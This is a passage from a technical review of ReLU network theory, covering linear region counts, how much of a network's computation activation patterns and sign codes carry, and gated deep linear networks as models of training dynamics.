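where T is a constant that depends on how large the gradients can become and how concentrated the biases are. The bound has no separate term for depth. The reason is easiest to see with one input. A unit adds a region each time its pre-activation crosses zero, and it can cross many times only if it swings over a wide range or if its bias sits precisely within a narrow band of oscillation. Random weights seldom produce either, and Hanin and Rolnick argue that gradient descent has difficulty learning them.

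They tested this on networks with three layers of 32 units, for which their estimate is about 96 regions along a line and 96²/2 = 4,608 in a plane. Networks trained on MNIST stayed close to 96 along lines through the data. Training on random labels, which forces a network to memorise, raised the counts only slightly. In all of these experiments, the number of regions stayed within a small constant factor of its value before training.

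The theorem does not guarantee this stability, because T need not stay small as the weights change. It also restricts the patterns only when units outnumber inputs. With fewer units than inputs, the bound becomes 2ᴺ. The MNIST network has 96 units and 784 inputs, so the theorem excludes no patterns over its whole input space. The network has few patterns along lines and in planes, but the set of inputs it receives in use may not resemble a line or a plane.

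Exact counts from 2026 agree with the estimate for inputs with few dimensions. Gaines and Bi start from the region containing any one input and use linear programming to find which of its inequalities form its faces. Flipping the gate for each face gives the neighbouring region, and the search continues until it finds no new ones. Networks with four layers of 16 units, trained to separate three clusters of points, had about 624,000 regions with 4 inputs and 5.0 million with 5. A single layer of 64 units would have 679,121 and 8.3 million, so spreading the same units over four layers did not increase the count. For two networks with 128 units and 8 or 10 inputs, a full count was infeasible, and they stopped the search at 8 million regions.

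The training objective can matter more than the early experiments suggested. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026) trained the same encoder in several ways on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, and counted regions in a plane near the data. An ordinary classifier had 78,178 regions and an accuracy of 80%. SimCLR, which learns without labels by matching altered copies of the same picture, had 8,080 regions and an accuracy of 76%. They conclude that region counts can indicate how good a network's representations are. Their results give this limited support, because MoCo, another method without labels, had more regions than SimCLR (35,996) but the lowest accuracy, 71%.

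Harder tasks do not always produce more activation patterns. Qi and colleagues trained small networks on increasing numbers of randomly labelled points and found that the number of regions could fall sharply, although the architecture's capacity was unchanged. In the hardest cases, the networks also failed to form useful decision boundaries. Hanin and Rolnick had seen a similar result at their highest level of memorisation, where the count did not rise and the network learned almost nothing. A low count may therefore reflect either failed training or a simple solution.

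### Why one explanation per pattern is too many

A network can produce many patterns even on the inputs it actually receives. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) studied a small transformer with 104,448 parameters. Given a sequence of three kinds of bracket, it outputs the current bracket, the nesting depth and whether the sequence has been valid so far. Each of its two layers contains a block of 256 ReLU units. Over 220,738 samples, the first block produced 67,313 distinct patterns and the second 145,834.

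On average, a pattern in the second block covered about 1.5 samples. At least 70,930 of those patterns, almost half, must have occurred only once, since there were too few samples for more of them to recur. Explaining a pattern that occurred once covers only one sample, like the single-example regions that Sudjianto and colleagues criticised, and a new input may well have a pattern that is not on the list. The two blocks together have at least as many patterns as the second block alone.

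The task is much simpler than the list. McCann's hand-written specification for it used 15 units, which shows that the number of patterns doesn't measure how many different things a network needs to do. The specification doesn't show that the trained network follows a 15-unit scheme, and McCann replaced it with one that keeps all 256 units in each block.

Woods and colleagues avoid the full list by starting from the region containing one input. To explain why a control policy did not choose some other action, they move outwards through neighbouring regions until they reach one where the policy chooses that action. This gives exact answers about particular decisions, but describing the whole network requires a way to treat many patterns together, such as clustering them.

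The affine maps give a reason to expect that this is possible, because they have far less freedom than their number suggests. *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties*, by Alexandr and Montúfar, gives all the polynomial equations that link the maps of different patterns for most networks with one hidden layer and no biases. Each unit has a fixed matrix, the product of its outgoing and incoming weights. The map for a pattern is the sum of the active units' matrices, so opening a particular gate adds the same matrix wherever in input space it opens. Each of these matrices has rank at most 1, as does the matrix of any subnetwork that narrows to a single unit. All the equations follow from these facts.

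In a network with two inputs, three hidden units and two outputs, three boundaries through the origin divide the input plane into six regions. Each region has its own map with four entries, which makes 24 numbers in total. Only nine of them can vary independently, because the six maps combine the contributions of the same three units in different ways.

With more layers, opening a gate no longer has one fixed effect, because later gates decide how much of the change reaches the output.

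## How much of the computation the gates carry

The gates for an input select an affine map, but the output also depends on the numbers that pass through the active units. In the three-unit network, the inputs (1, 4) and (2.7, 4) have the same activation pattern, but their outputs are 3 and −0.4. If the sign of the output determines the class, the gates alone can't separate these two inputs. Large trained networks may be different, and several groups have tested whether the activation pattern holds nearly everything such a network has learned.

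### New weights behind fixed gates

A ReLU unit uses the same weights to set its gate and to compute the value it passes on. *Decoupling Gating from Linearity* (Fiat, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2019) separates the two roles. Its gated linear unit has one vector, u, for the gate and another, w, for the value, so it outputs w · x when u · x is positive and zero otherwise. Gradient descent can't train a 0-or-1 gate directly, so Fiat and colleagues drew each u at random and left it fixed.

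If a network has d inputs and one hidden layer of k units with fixed random gates, its output is linear in kd adjustable weights. Fitting m examples exactly then means solving m linear equations, which in general takes at least m/d units. Fiat and colleagues proved that, for suitably random data, m/d units are also enough up to a logarithmic factor, while the best comparable guarantee for ReLU networks required about m²/d. They concluded that random gates give a network enough expressive power, but allowed that using the same weights for the gate and the linear part sometimes leads a ReLU network to a better solution.

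Lakshminarayanan and Singh's deep gated network uses these units in every layer. A feature network supplies the gates, and a value network learns the weights. This design makes it possible to measure how much better learned gates are than random ones. Their main test used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and networks with four convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at every position in the image. The value network started from random weights each time.

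| Source of the gates | Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Random feature network, frozen | 67.09% |
| Feature network trained together with the value network | 77.12% |
| Trained ReLU network, frozen | 79.68% |
| The network's own gates (ordinary ReLU network) | 80.32% |

Frozen learned gates recovered 12.6 of the 13.2 percentage points of accuracy separating random gates from the ordinary network. On MNIST, that gap was only about 2 points, so a test on easy data could make random gates look nearly sufficient. Lakshminarayanan and Singh also copied the gates from six stages of one training run on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 72% with gates taken after 10 passes through the data and 79.43% with gates taken after 60, so the later changes still helped, even if activation patterns stabilise during training.

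Lakshminarayanan and Singh conclude that the gates hold almost all the useful information. They add that learning the gates explains why ordinary networks beat the infinite-width tangent kernel, which scores 77.43% on CIFAR-10. The comparison with the kernel is loose, because that score comes from an earlier experiment in which the corresponding finite network reached 83.30%. Their first conclusion depends on the architecture. In a convolutional network without an averaging layer, trained by plain stochastic gradient descent, random gates gave 58.92%, learned gates 63.06% and the ordinary network 67.02%, so learning the gates closed only about half of the gap between random gates and the ordinary network.

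Describing the information as stored in the gates is also misleading, because the value network still learns from all the labelled training images and reaches 67% even with random gates. The experiment does show that a network with good gates can relearn its other weights from scratch. But computing those gates for a new image requires running the whole feature network, with its trained weights and the full activations of every layer, so the result still depends heavily on the original weights.

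### Shuffled layers, constant inputs and linear gates

In later work, Lakshminarayanan and Singh replaced the value network's copy of the image with a vector of ones, so that it received information about the image only through the gates. They also shuffled the gates between layers, letting the feature network's third layer control the value network's first, for example, and kept the new order throughout training and testing.

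Using a constant input and shuffling the order of the gates both had little effect on accuracy. *Explicitising the Implicit Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks via Duality* (Lakshminarayanan, Singh and Rajkumar, 2022) reports 93.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for VGG-16, a standard 16-layer image classifier, and 93.5% for its gated version. The gated version reached 93.4% with a constant input, and 93.5% with a constant input and shuffled gates. For a four-layer network with a constant input, accuracy averaged 79.3% across all 23 alternative gate orders, compared with 79.0% in the normal order and 80.4% for the ordinary network. The neural path kernel predicts that the order won't matter, because it multiplies the agreement between gates across layers, and a product does not depend on the order of its factors.

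Lakshminarayanan and colleagues infer that interpreting the value network's hidden activations is pointless, and that the results are hard to reconcile with the usual view that networks build up features layer by layer. The inference about the value network is reasonable, but the broader claim doesn't extend to ordinary ReLU networks. In every test, the feature network received the image and kept its layers in order, so it could have built up features in the usual way and passed on the results as gates. An ordinary network has no separate feature network, and each layer's activations determine the next layer's gates.

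The deep linearly gated network is a partial answer to this objection. In their 2021 paper, Lakshminarayanan and Singh removed the ReLUs from the feature network, which makes every pre-activation in it an affine function of the image. Each gate then has a single flat boundary that never bends, whichever layer it belongs to. The value network still multiplies gates along its paths, so the output remains nonlinear. The 2022 paper gives these accuracies for VGG-16, including results on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes:

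| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Purely linear | 37.8% | 15.4% |
| Linearly gated | 87.0% | 61.5% |
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 73.4% |

Lakshminarayanan and Singh report that the linearly gated network recovers more than 83.5% of the performance of ordinary networks. This figure is the gated network's accuracy divided by the ordinary network's. The lowest ratio is for VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, where 61.5% divided by 73.4% is about 83.8%; on CIFAR-10 the ratio is 93%. These ratios make the loss look small, but on CIFAR-100 the error rate rises from 26.6% to 38.5%, an increase of about 45%.

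Even so, gates with flat boundaries account for most of the improvement over a linear network. Much of the remaining improvement seems to require boundaries that bend, since gated networks with ReLUs in the feature network came within about 3% of ordinary ones. Adding max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch, raised the linearly gated network to 92.1% and 69.1%. But max-pooling is nonlinear, so the gates no longer have flat boundaries.

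### Classifying images by signs alone

Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Sign Code*, examine trained networks without training new weights behind the gates. They write each unit's output as a sign, +1 or −1, times a magnitude. They give zero the sign −1, so a ReLU unit whose gate is off has sign −1 and magnitude 0. The signs in a ReLU network are therefore its activation pattern, with +1 for on and −1 for off.

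Their first test classified images using only the signs in the last hidden layer. For each test image, they found the 15 training images whose signs were closest in Hamming distance and chose the most common class among them. They trained 540 networks, covering three architectures, four activation functions, three image datasets, five training set sizes and three random seeds. The architectures were fully connected networks, residual networks (ResNets, in which skip connections carry each block's input past the block) and vision transformers. The signs gave about the same accuracy as the network itself in wide, deep networks, but much lower accuracy in narrow or shallow ones.

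Göring and colleagues describe the gap as shrinking steadily with width and depth, but one of their checks found a larger gap in a wider network. In eight-layer fully connected networks trained on photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset), the gap was about 1 point at width 256 and 5 points at width 1,024.

Srivastava and colleagues had run a similar test in 2014. On MNIST, the gates of a ReLU network's last hidden layer gave 158 errors on 10,000 images, against 161 for the network itself. They also tested the activation values, which *The Sign Code* did not. On CIFAR-100, they used maxout units, which pass on the largest of a small group of values. The error rate was 43.6% using only a record of which value was largest in each group, 37.5% using the activation values and 34.5% for the network itself. The sizes of the activations therefore added information missing from the binary record.

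Signs should be sufficient in wide networks because the errors from ignoring magnitudes partly cancel. Göring and colleagues replace each magnitude in the last hidden layer with its average over all inputs that give the unit the same sign. In a ReLU network, this average is zero when the gate is off and a fixed positive number when it is on. The score for a class is then a sum of fixed contributions from the units that are on. If these contributions favour the right class on average, its total advantage grows in proportion to the number of units, d. The total error grows only as √d if the units' errors are roughly independent. Making the layer four times as wide then doubles the ratio of advantage to error.

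Depth also matters, because the votes barely favour any class in a network with one hidden layer. On SVHN, in fully connected networks with the smooth activation function SiLU, the votes chose the same class as the full network for fewer than 35% of test images when there was one hidden layer. They agreed for more than 80% when there were at least four layers of at least 64 units. The argument is less secure for the widest networks, where the correlation between different units' errors reached 0.6.

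These results concern the last hidden layer. The signs there depend partly on magnitudes in earlier layers, so a classifier that reads only those signs still benefits from magnitudes indirectly.

### Changing signs and magnitudes separately

To test what the networks depend on, Göring and colleagues changed the activations of fully connected networks classifying SVHN and ResNets classifying CIFAR-10. In one intervention, they negated the outputs of randomly chosen units in every hidden layer. Negating 20% of the units reduced accuracy to about 10%, which is chance for ten classes, in both architectures and with all four activation functions.

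In the other intervention, they ran the network normally and recorded every unit's sign. They then ran it again, keeping those signs but replacing each magnitude with the absolute value of a draw from a standard normal distribution. With all magnitudes replaced, the ResNets still reached 93–95%. The fully connected networks lost about 36 points with ReLU, 34 with GELU, 32 with SiLU and only 2 with tanh, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. Göring and colleagues conclude that classification depends far more on signs than on precise magnitudes.

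However, negating a ReLU unit's output differs from switching its gate. Negation turns an active unit's output of 3 into −3, which no ReLU can produce, and it has no effect on an inactive unit, whose output is already zero. At (1, 4) in the three-unit network, negating the first unit lowers the top unit's pre-activation from 4 to −2 and the output from 3 to −1. Closing its gate would lower them only to 1 and 0. Negation changes an active unit's contribution twice as much as closing its gate does, so the collapse at 20% probably exaggerates how sensitive ReLU networks are to errors in their gates. Closing a random 20% of the active gates would be a fairer test.

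The intervention on magnitudes has a different problem because the recorded signs were computed from the true magnitudes. In the three-unit network, both first-layer gates are on for the inputs (1, 4) and (4, 5), but the top gate is on only for the first. The difference comes entirely from the first-layer magnitudes, which are 3 and 1 for the first input and 1 and 5 for the second. If we randomised those magnitudes but enforced the recorded signs, the top gate would still be correct for both inputs.

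Göring and colleagues acknowledge this limit, saying that they test what remains when the signs are held fixed, not whether the network could recover the signs from corrupted magnitudes. They enforce the signs because random magnitudes would otherwise flip signs in later layers. But those flips would occur because the network uses magnitudes to compute its later gates.

Enforcing the signs also makes the test narrower than it appears. When all magnitudes are random, the last hidden layer of a fully connected network contains only its recorded signs and new random numbers. The earlier layers therefore cannot affect the result, and randomising every layer is equivalent to randomising only the last one. The same is true of the ResNets if the replacement includes the output of the final block, as the phrase "all hidden layers" in the appendix implies. The ResNets' high accuracy therefore confirms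 that the last layer's signs are enough to identify the class, but it provides little evidence about magnitudes in earlier layers. Göring and colleagues attribute the ResNets' resilience to their skip connections. Another possible reason is that a ResNet averages its last layer over all positions in the image, which would smooth out random magnitudes.

The 36-point loss in ReLU networks is also hard to interpret. The formula multiplies each recorded sign by a random magnitude, so a unit that is off would output a random negative number instead of zero. The appendix doesn't mention an exception for such units. If there was none, some of the loss would come from these incorrect outputs, and the experiment would overstate how much ReLU networks depend on their magnitudes. The smooth functions have a milder version of the same problem. GELU never outputs less than about −0.17 and SiLU never less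 than about −0.28, but the random negative values average −0.8.

Göring and colleagues offer another explanation for the losses. The output of tanh at −z is the negative of its output at z. The other three functions also have a component that is the same at z and −z, which can't be inferred from the sign. At z = 1 this component is 0.50 for ReLU, 0.34 for GELU and 0.23 for SiLU. These values match the order of the losses but not their sizes. SiLU's component is less than half of ReLU's, but its loss is only 4 points smaller.

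### Breaking up the patterns that a class shares

A network's sign patterns could be enough to classify its training images, but they would help little with new images if every image had an unrelated pattern. Göring and colleagues measured the share of an image's nearest neighbours, by Hamming distance between patterns, that belonged to the same class. Across fully connected networks of different sizes, this share rose with test accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

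They then added a penalty to the training objective that applies when images of the same class activate the same units. With the penalty, a SiLU network with eight layers of 1,024 units still reached 97% accuracy on its SVHN training images, but its test accuracy was about 40%, compared with about 83% without the penalty. ReLU and GELU networks also deteriorated sharply, while tanh networks were partly resistant.

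The penalty discourages images from sharing active units, which is a stricter requirement than making their signs uncorrelated. Suppose two images each activate four of eight units and have two active units in common. Their signs agree for four units and differ for the other four, so the signs are uncorrelated, but the penalty can still push the number of shared active units towards zero.

Göring and colleagues regard the result as causal evidence that similar signs within a class help networks generalise, though they accept that the penalty may affect correlated properties. For ReLU networks, the experiment cannot separate the effect of gates from that of magnitudes. Two images with no active units in common also have no non-zero activations in common, so the penalty removes the similarity between their magnitudes as well as their gates. The experiment does show that networks can fit their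 training images without sharing active units within a class, and that such networks generalise badly. This agrees with the neural path kernel, which is zero for two inputs that share no active paths.

### Gates without a sharp switch

GELU and SiLU have smooth gates, but away from zero their output still has the same sign as the pre-activation, so the sign can take the place of a gate. In the classifiers that Göring and colleagues tested, the signs were about as informative for these functions as for ReLU. An activation pattern can therefore be a useful description of a network that has no exact linear regions. (Softplus, another smooth function, always has a positive output. For it they suggest using the sign of the pre-activation, but they did not test this.)

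A smooth unit still produces output when its pre-activation is negative. At −1, GELU outputs −0.16 and SiLU −0.27. Göring and colleagues measure the asymmetry as the difference between a unit's average magnitudes on the positive and negative sides, divided by their sum. This measure is 1 for ReLU and close to 0 for tanh. In six-layer SiLU networks, it averaged 0.94 at width 64 but 0.37 at width 4,096. A value of 0.94 means that the positive side is about 32 times as large as the negative side, and 0.37 means that it is about twice as large. An "active subnetwork" of positive units would therefore leave out a substantial part of what the wider networks compute.

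All of this evidence comes from classifiers of small images, and Göring and colleagues leave language modelling and regression to future work. Regression probably depends more on magnitudes than classification does, because it has to predict a number, while a classifier only has to give the right class the highest score.

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, found related evidence in language models. They studied the residual stream, the vector that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. When they kept the signs of the final vector and set all its magnitudes to 1, four models retained 56–94% of their top-five accuracy at predicting the next token. They also corrupted a word in the prompt and restored only the correct signs at one early layer. Across eight models, this recovered a median of 94–100% of the lost probability of the right answer. The later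 layers ran freely, so this second test avoids the problem of enforced signs. However, the signs in the residual stream are not gates, because no activation function switches its coordinates on or off.

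## How training selects among possible pathways

The course of training is hard to calculate for a ReLU network because its gates change only as a side effect of weight updates. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, avoided this difficulty by studying networks in which the researcher chooses the gates. Their theory predicts which of several pathways will learn fastest, and Jarvis and colleagues used it to predict what ReLU networks learn.

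### Gated deep linear networks

A gated deep linear network is a directed graph whose nodes are layers of units and whose edges are weight matrices. Nodes and edges have gates, which multiply whatever passes through them by 0 or 1. Each node adds up the inputs from its incoming edges and applies no ReLU. The dataset includes the gate values for each training example, along with its target, so training changes only the weights.

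A pathway is a chain of edges from an input node to an output node. It is active for an example only if every gate along it is 1, in which case it multiplies the input by the product of its weight matrices.

One of Saxe and colleagues' examples has two equally likely contexts. The input is a pair of numbers, x₁ and x₂, each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The target is x₁ in context 1 and x₂ in context 2. A single pathway that is always on makes the network linear, and its best output is (x₁ + x₂)/2 in both contexts. If each context has its own pathway, one pathway learns to output x₁ and the other x₂, which solves the task.

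Gradient descent on the squared error of a gated network depends on the data only through two kinds of averages. The input–output correlation is the average product of the target and the input, and the input correlation is the average product of the input coordinates with each other. Each pathway has its own version of these averages, in which every example that switches the pathway off counts as zero.

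The always-on pathway has an input–output correlation of 1/6 for each coordinate and an input correlation of 1/3, so its final weights are both 1/2. The pathway for context 1 has input–output correlations of 1/6 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, because x₂ is irrelevant to the target in that context. Its input correlation is 1/6, so its final weights are 1 and 0.

The gates appear nowhere else in the learning equations. Each pathway therefore learns like a linear network with its own effective dataset, except that pathways can affect each other's errors. If two pathways are on for the same example and lead to the same output, their contributions add, so what one learns reduces the error left for the other.

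### The learning equation for one mode

The speed of learning depends on the singular values of the input–output correlation matrix. Any matrix is a sum of modes, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength, called its singular value. A mode multiplies the input's component along the input direction by the singular value and places the result along the output direction. In a correlation matrix, a large singular value means that one direction of the input is strongly related to one direction of the target.

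Two assumptions allow each mode to have its own learning equation:

- The correlation matrices can be diagonalised together. This means that the modes' input directions are also directions along which the inputs are uncorrelated with each other.
- The weights are aligned with the modes, so that each weight matrix passes on every mode separately instead of mixing them.

Now consider a pathway with one hidden layer, and so two weight matrices. For one mode, let s be the singular value of the pathway's input–output correlation and d the average squared size of the input along the mode's direction. Let a be the mode's strength in the product of the two weight matrices. If both matrices contribute the same strength b, then a = b², and gradient descent with very small steps gives

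τ · db/dt = b(s − ad), and therefore τ · da/dt = 2a(s − ad).

The constant τ is inversely proportional to the learning rate. The bracket is the error that remains, and it reaches zero when a = s/d. The factor a makes learning slow at first, because a change in one layer has little effect while the other layer's weights are small. From a starting strength a₀, the solution is

a(t) = (s/d) / (1 + (s/(d·a₀) − 1) · e^(−2st/τ)).

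This is an S-shaped curve that reaches half its final height at

t = (τ/2s) · ln(s/(d·a₀) − 1).

This time is inversely proportional to s but depends only logarithmically on the starting strength. With a₀ = 0.001 and a final strength of 1, a mode reaches half its final strength after about 6.9τ if s is 0.5 and 13.8τ if s is 0.25.

This helps to explain a result in *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Effectively Linear Networks?* (2024), which proves that two-layer ReLU networks without biases learn exactly half as fast as linear ones on a general class of datasets. Suppose that for every input x with target y, the dataset also contains −x with target −y. The product of target and input is the same for both, but a unit without a bias is on for only one of them. Its effective correlation is therefore half that of an ungated unit, so learning takes twice as long.

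Jarvis and colleagues note that if the first assumption fails, the equations gain an extra matrix but may still be useful. The second assumption is stricter, and its main support comes from networks with small initial weights. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) proves that when a two-layer linear network starts with small weights, they grow exponentially along each mode at a rate set by that mode's singular value. The mode with the largest singular value therefore outgrows the others while all the weights are still small.

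If the initial weights have size ε, then by the time the strongest mode's weights reach about 1, everything else is about ε^(1 − s₂/s₁), where s₁ and s₂ are the two largest singular values. With ε = 0.0001, this is 0.01 if s₂ is half of s₁, but 0.4 if s₂ is 90% of s₁. Alignment is therefore much weaker when the modes have similar strengths. *Early Alignment is a Two-Edged Sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2025) analyses a similar early phase in ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

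### The neural race

A weight matrix in a larger network can belong to many pathways. Saxe and colleagues' general equation for its strength in one mode, b, has a term for each pathway p that uses it:

τ · db/dt = Σₚ (product of the other strengths along p) · (s(p) − Σⱼ aⱼ · d(j, p)).

Here s(p) is the singular value for pathway p's effective dataset. The inner sum runs over all pathways j that lead to the same output as p, and d(j, p) is their shared input correlation, which is zero if no example switches both on. Other things being equal, a pathway with a stronger input–output correlation learns faster. A weight matrix also learns faster if more pathways use it, because the outer sum has more terms. Once a fast pathway has fitted its examples, the bracket is close to zero for any other pathway that is on only for those examples, so that pathway stops growing. Saxe and colleagues call this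 competition a neural race.

A routing task illustrates the effect of sharing. A network has M groups of inputs, called input domains, and M groups of outputs, called output domains. Each example enters through one input domain and leaves through one output domain, and the required mapping is the same for every route. Each domain has its own weight matrix, and a hidden matrix connects the input and output sides.

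When all routes are trained, each input or output matrix is on M routes, but a fully shared hidden matrix is on all M². The hidden matrix should therefore end up about √M times as strong as the others, and simulations with seven domains agreed well with this prediction.

The network could also solve the task with a separate hidden pathway for every route, but the equations show that it learns faster when routes share a pathway. With ten domains and equal strengths and errors, full sharing makes the hidden weights learn 100 times as fast as they would in separate pathways, and the input and output weights ten times as fast. The shared solution also works for untrained routes, because the input weights for each domain learn to produce the same internal code, and the output weights for each domain learn to map that code to the correct output.

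In Saxe and colleagues' simulations, the shared solution reliably dominated once training covered about 40% of the routes. They found a similar threshold with rotated and scrambled versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, using up to 10,000 routes. In all these experiments, the researchers supplied the gates that selected the input and output domains, so the results show which solution develops with given gates, but not whether a network would find those gates itself.

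### Imitating a ReLU network

To apply the theory to ReLU networks, Jarvis and colleagues define the rectified linear network (ReLN), a gated deep linear network whose gates make its output equal to a particular ReLU network's output on every training example throughout training.

A ReLN always exists, because a gated network with the same units and initial weights as the ReLU network can copy each ReLU unit's gate for each example. The outputs agree because ReLU(z) = g · z, where z is the unit's input and g is its gate. The gradients also agree because the derivative of a ReLU is its gate, so both networks make the same weight updates and remain identical.

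The argument holds only if the copied gates change whenever a ReLU gate flips, so it does not guarantee that a network with constant gates, which Jarvis and colleagues use for their one-hidden-layer results, can imitate the ReLU network. A direct copy is also uninformative, since it can have as many pathways as the original has units. To find a ReLN with few pathways, one can propose a small set of gates and test whether it reproduces the ReLU network's training, or cluster the gates of the trained units.

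Saxe and colleagues had already taken the first approach with the standard XOR task. Its inputs are the four points (±1, ±1), and the target depends on whether the two signs differ. Their gated network had four pathways, each active for one example and each with a singular value of √2/4, or about 0.354. The predicted loss curve closely matched ten training runs of ReLU networks with 128 hidden units and small initial weights. The ReLU units' input weights also fell into four groups, matching the number of pathways.

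### XOR with a linear solution available

Plain XOR has no linear solution, so it cannot test whether training prefers one. Jarvis and colleagues added a third coordinate, equal to the target times a constant D:

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −D | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | D | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | D | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −D | −1 |

If D is positive, the linear function x₃/D gives every target exactly. If D is zero, the task is plain XOR again. Jarvis and colleagues compared two sets of gates.

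With gates set by class, one pathway is on for both positive examples and another for both negative ones. The input–output correlation for the positive pathway is

¼ · [(1, −1, D) + (−1, 1, D)] = (0, 0, D/2).

The first two coordinates cancel, leaving only the linear solution. The singular value of a single row is its Euclidean length, here D/2. The negative pathway has the same singular value by symmetry. Together, the two pathways learn the function x₃/D.

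With gates set by example, there are four pathways, each on for one example. For the second example in the table, the correlation is ¼ · (1, −1, D). Nothing cancels, and its length is

¼ · √(1 + 1 + D²) = √(1/8 + D²/16).

A pathway gated by class therefore learns from twice as many examples, but can only use one of the three coordinates.

ReLU units can produce both sets of gates. A unit with input weights (0, 0, 1) is on for exactly the two positive examples. A unit with input weights (1, −1, D) has a pre-activation of 2 + D² for its own example, D² − 2 for the other positive example and −D² for the two negative ones. It is on only for its own example as long as D is at most √2.

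| D | s, gated by class | s, gated by example | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.354 | by example |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | by example |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.433 | by class |

The two singular values are equal when D²/4 = 1/8 + D²/16. Multiplying by 16 gives 4D² = 2 + D², so D = √(2/3), or about 0.816.

A modest difference in singular values can produce a large difference in growth, because growth is exponential at first. At D = 0.5, when the example-gated modes have grown a million-fold, the class-gated modes have grown only 10,000-fold. At D = 1, the class-gated modes grow faster, but the gap is smaller. When they have grown a million-fold, the example-gated modes have grown about 157,000-fold.

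Jarvis and colleagues trained ReLU networks with 128 hidden units at several values of D. Throughout the range, the loss curve closely matched that of the faster gated network. For D between zero and about 0.816, training therefore appears to select a nonlinear solution even though a linear one would fit the data perfectly. In the slides for their 2025 conference talk, they conclude that ReLU networks sometimes learn a nonlinear solution when a linear one is possible, but always learn the solution that can be learned fastest.

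The word "always" is too strong for this experiment, which compares two hand-picked sets of gates on four data points. Jarvis and colleagues also calculated the two gated networks' learning curves separately, so the idea that the two pathways compete within a single ReLU network is an inference from how its learning curve matches the faster of the two. The inference is plausible because units of both kinds would reduce the same errors, and those that grew first would leave little for the rest to learn.

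The crossover is also approximate, because learning time depends slightly on a mode's final strength as well as on s. If every mode starts at a strength of 10⁻⁶, the formulas give equal learning times at D ≈ 0.87, measured to a loss of 0.2, the criterion that Jarvis and colleagues used.

Their derivation contains one apparent slip, in the value of d for the example-gated pathways. They print 1/8 + D²/16, but the average squared input is 1/2 + D²/4. The printed value would make the final loss −1.5, but a squared error cannot be negative. The crossover at √(2/3) is unaffected because it depends only on s.

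### When the race has a different outcome

These predictions assume small initial weights, plain gradient descent and very small steps. Changing any of these can change which solution training reaches.

Saxe and colleagues varied the scale of the initial weights in the routing task. Networks fitted the trained routes at every scale they tried, but only those with small initial weights also worked on untrained routes. With large initial weights, the regime that the neural tangent kernel describes, each input domain kept its own random internal code throughout training, and no shared code developed.

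The optimiser also affects the order in which a network learns different modes. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) studied Muon, an optimiser used for large models such as DeepSeek-V4. Muon sets all the non-zero singular values of each weight update to approximately 1, so a strong correlation no longer makes a mode grow faster. Under Spectral GD, a simplified version of Muon, all modes of a two-layer linear network grow at the same rate. Weaker modes finish first because they have less far to grow, which is the opposite of the order under gradient descent.

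Dragutinović and colleagues compared Spectral GD with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on a routing task with seven input and seven output domains, training only 14 of the 49 routes. Both optimisers fitted the trained routes. The network trained with SGD also gave the right outputs on the other 35, and its hidden matrix had a rank of about 4, the minimum for the task. The network trained with Spectral GD had a hidden matrix of much higher rank and failed to generalise to the untrained routes. Whether a network learns the shared solution therefore depends on how the optimiser turns correlations into learning speeds, as well as on what the architecture makes easiest to represent. SGD generalised after training on 29% of the routes, so the 40% threshold that Saxe and colleagues found is not a general constant.

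Step size can matter when several pathways could learn the same mode. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, analysed parallel, ungated linear pathways that all receive the same data. If each pathway has L weight matrices of equal strength, its overall strength a grows at a rate proportional to a^(2 − 2/L). For L = 2, the rate is proportional to a, so a pathway that starts twice as strong as another stays twice as strong. For larger L, the stronger pathway's lead widens, and with small steps one pathway eventually learns nearly all of the mode.

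Large learning rates can undo this concentration. Gradient descent can settle at a minimum only if the largest curvature of the loss there is below 2 divided by the learning rate. Kim and Lee show that, for pathways of L matrices with strengths a, the curvature for one mode is L times the sum of a^(2 − 2/L) over the pathways. With two pathways of 20 matrices each and a target strength of 1, the curvature is 20 if one pathway carries the whole mode, but only 10.7 if they share it equally. The single-pathway solution is therefore unstable at learning rates above 0.1. The weights oscillate, which transfers strength to the weaker pathway until the curvature is low enough. An equal split remains stable up to a learning rate of about 0.187.

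Kim and Lee observed the same redistribution in a small tanh network with three layers of weights per pathway, but did not test ReLU networks. Their formula gives no reason to expect it in networks with one hidden layer (L = 2), like those in the XOR experiments, because the curvature is then twice the total strength, however the pathways divide it.

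## Pathways shared between contexts

In the XOR experiment, a pathway that learned quickly left little for the others to learn. Jarvis and colleagues also trained ReLU networks on a task in which several pathways survive, because no single pathway gives the right output and each corrects errors that the others introduce.

### A task with three contexts

This is the contextual task from the discussion of single-layer gates. The network receives one-hot codes for an item and a context and has to list the item's properties. *A Mathematical Theory of Context Controlled Semantic Development* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) describes a short version of the experiment with eight items and three contexts, which makes 24 inputs. For example, all the items are alive, only the animals can move, and only the birds have feathers.

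The outputs form four blocks. The network should output the properties in the first block in every context. Each of the other three blocks belongs to one context and should be all zeros in the other two.

The networks had one hidden layer of 700 ReLU units and initial weights on a scale of 10⁻⁷. To interpret them, Jarvis and colleagues looked for a rectified linear network, the gated linear network that reproduces a ReLU network's training. They found one with four pathways. A common pathway is on for every input, and three contextual pathways are each on in a different pair of contexts (1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3). Its loss curve, sampled outputs and relative distances between hidden-layer responses closely matched those of the ReLU network.

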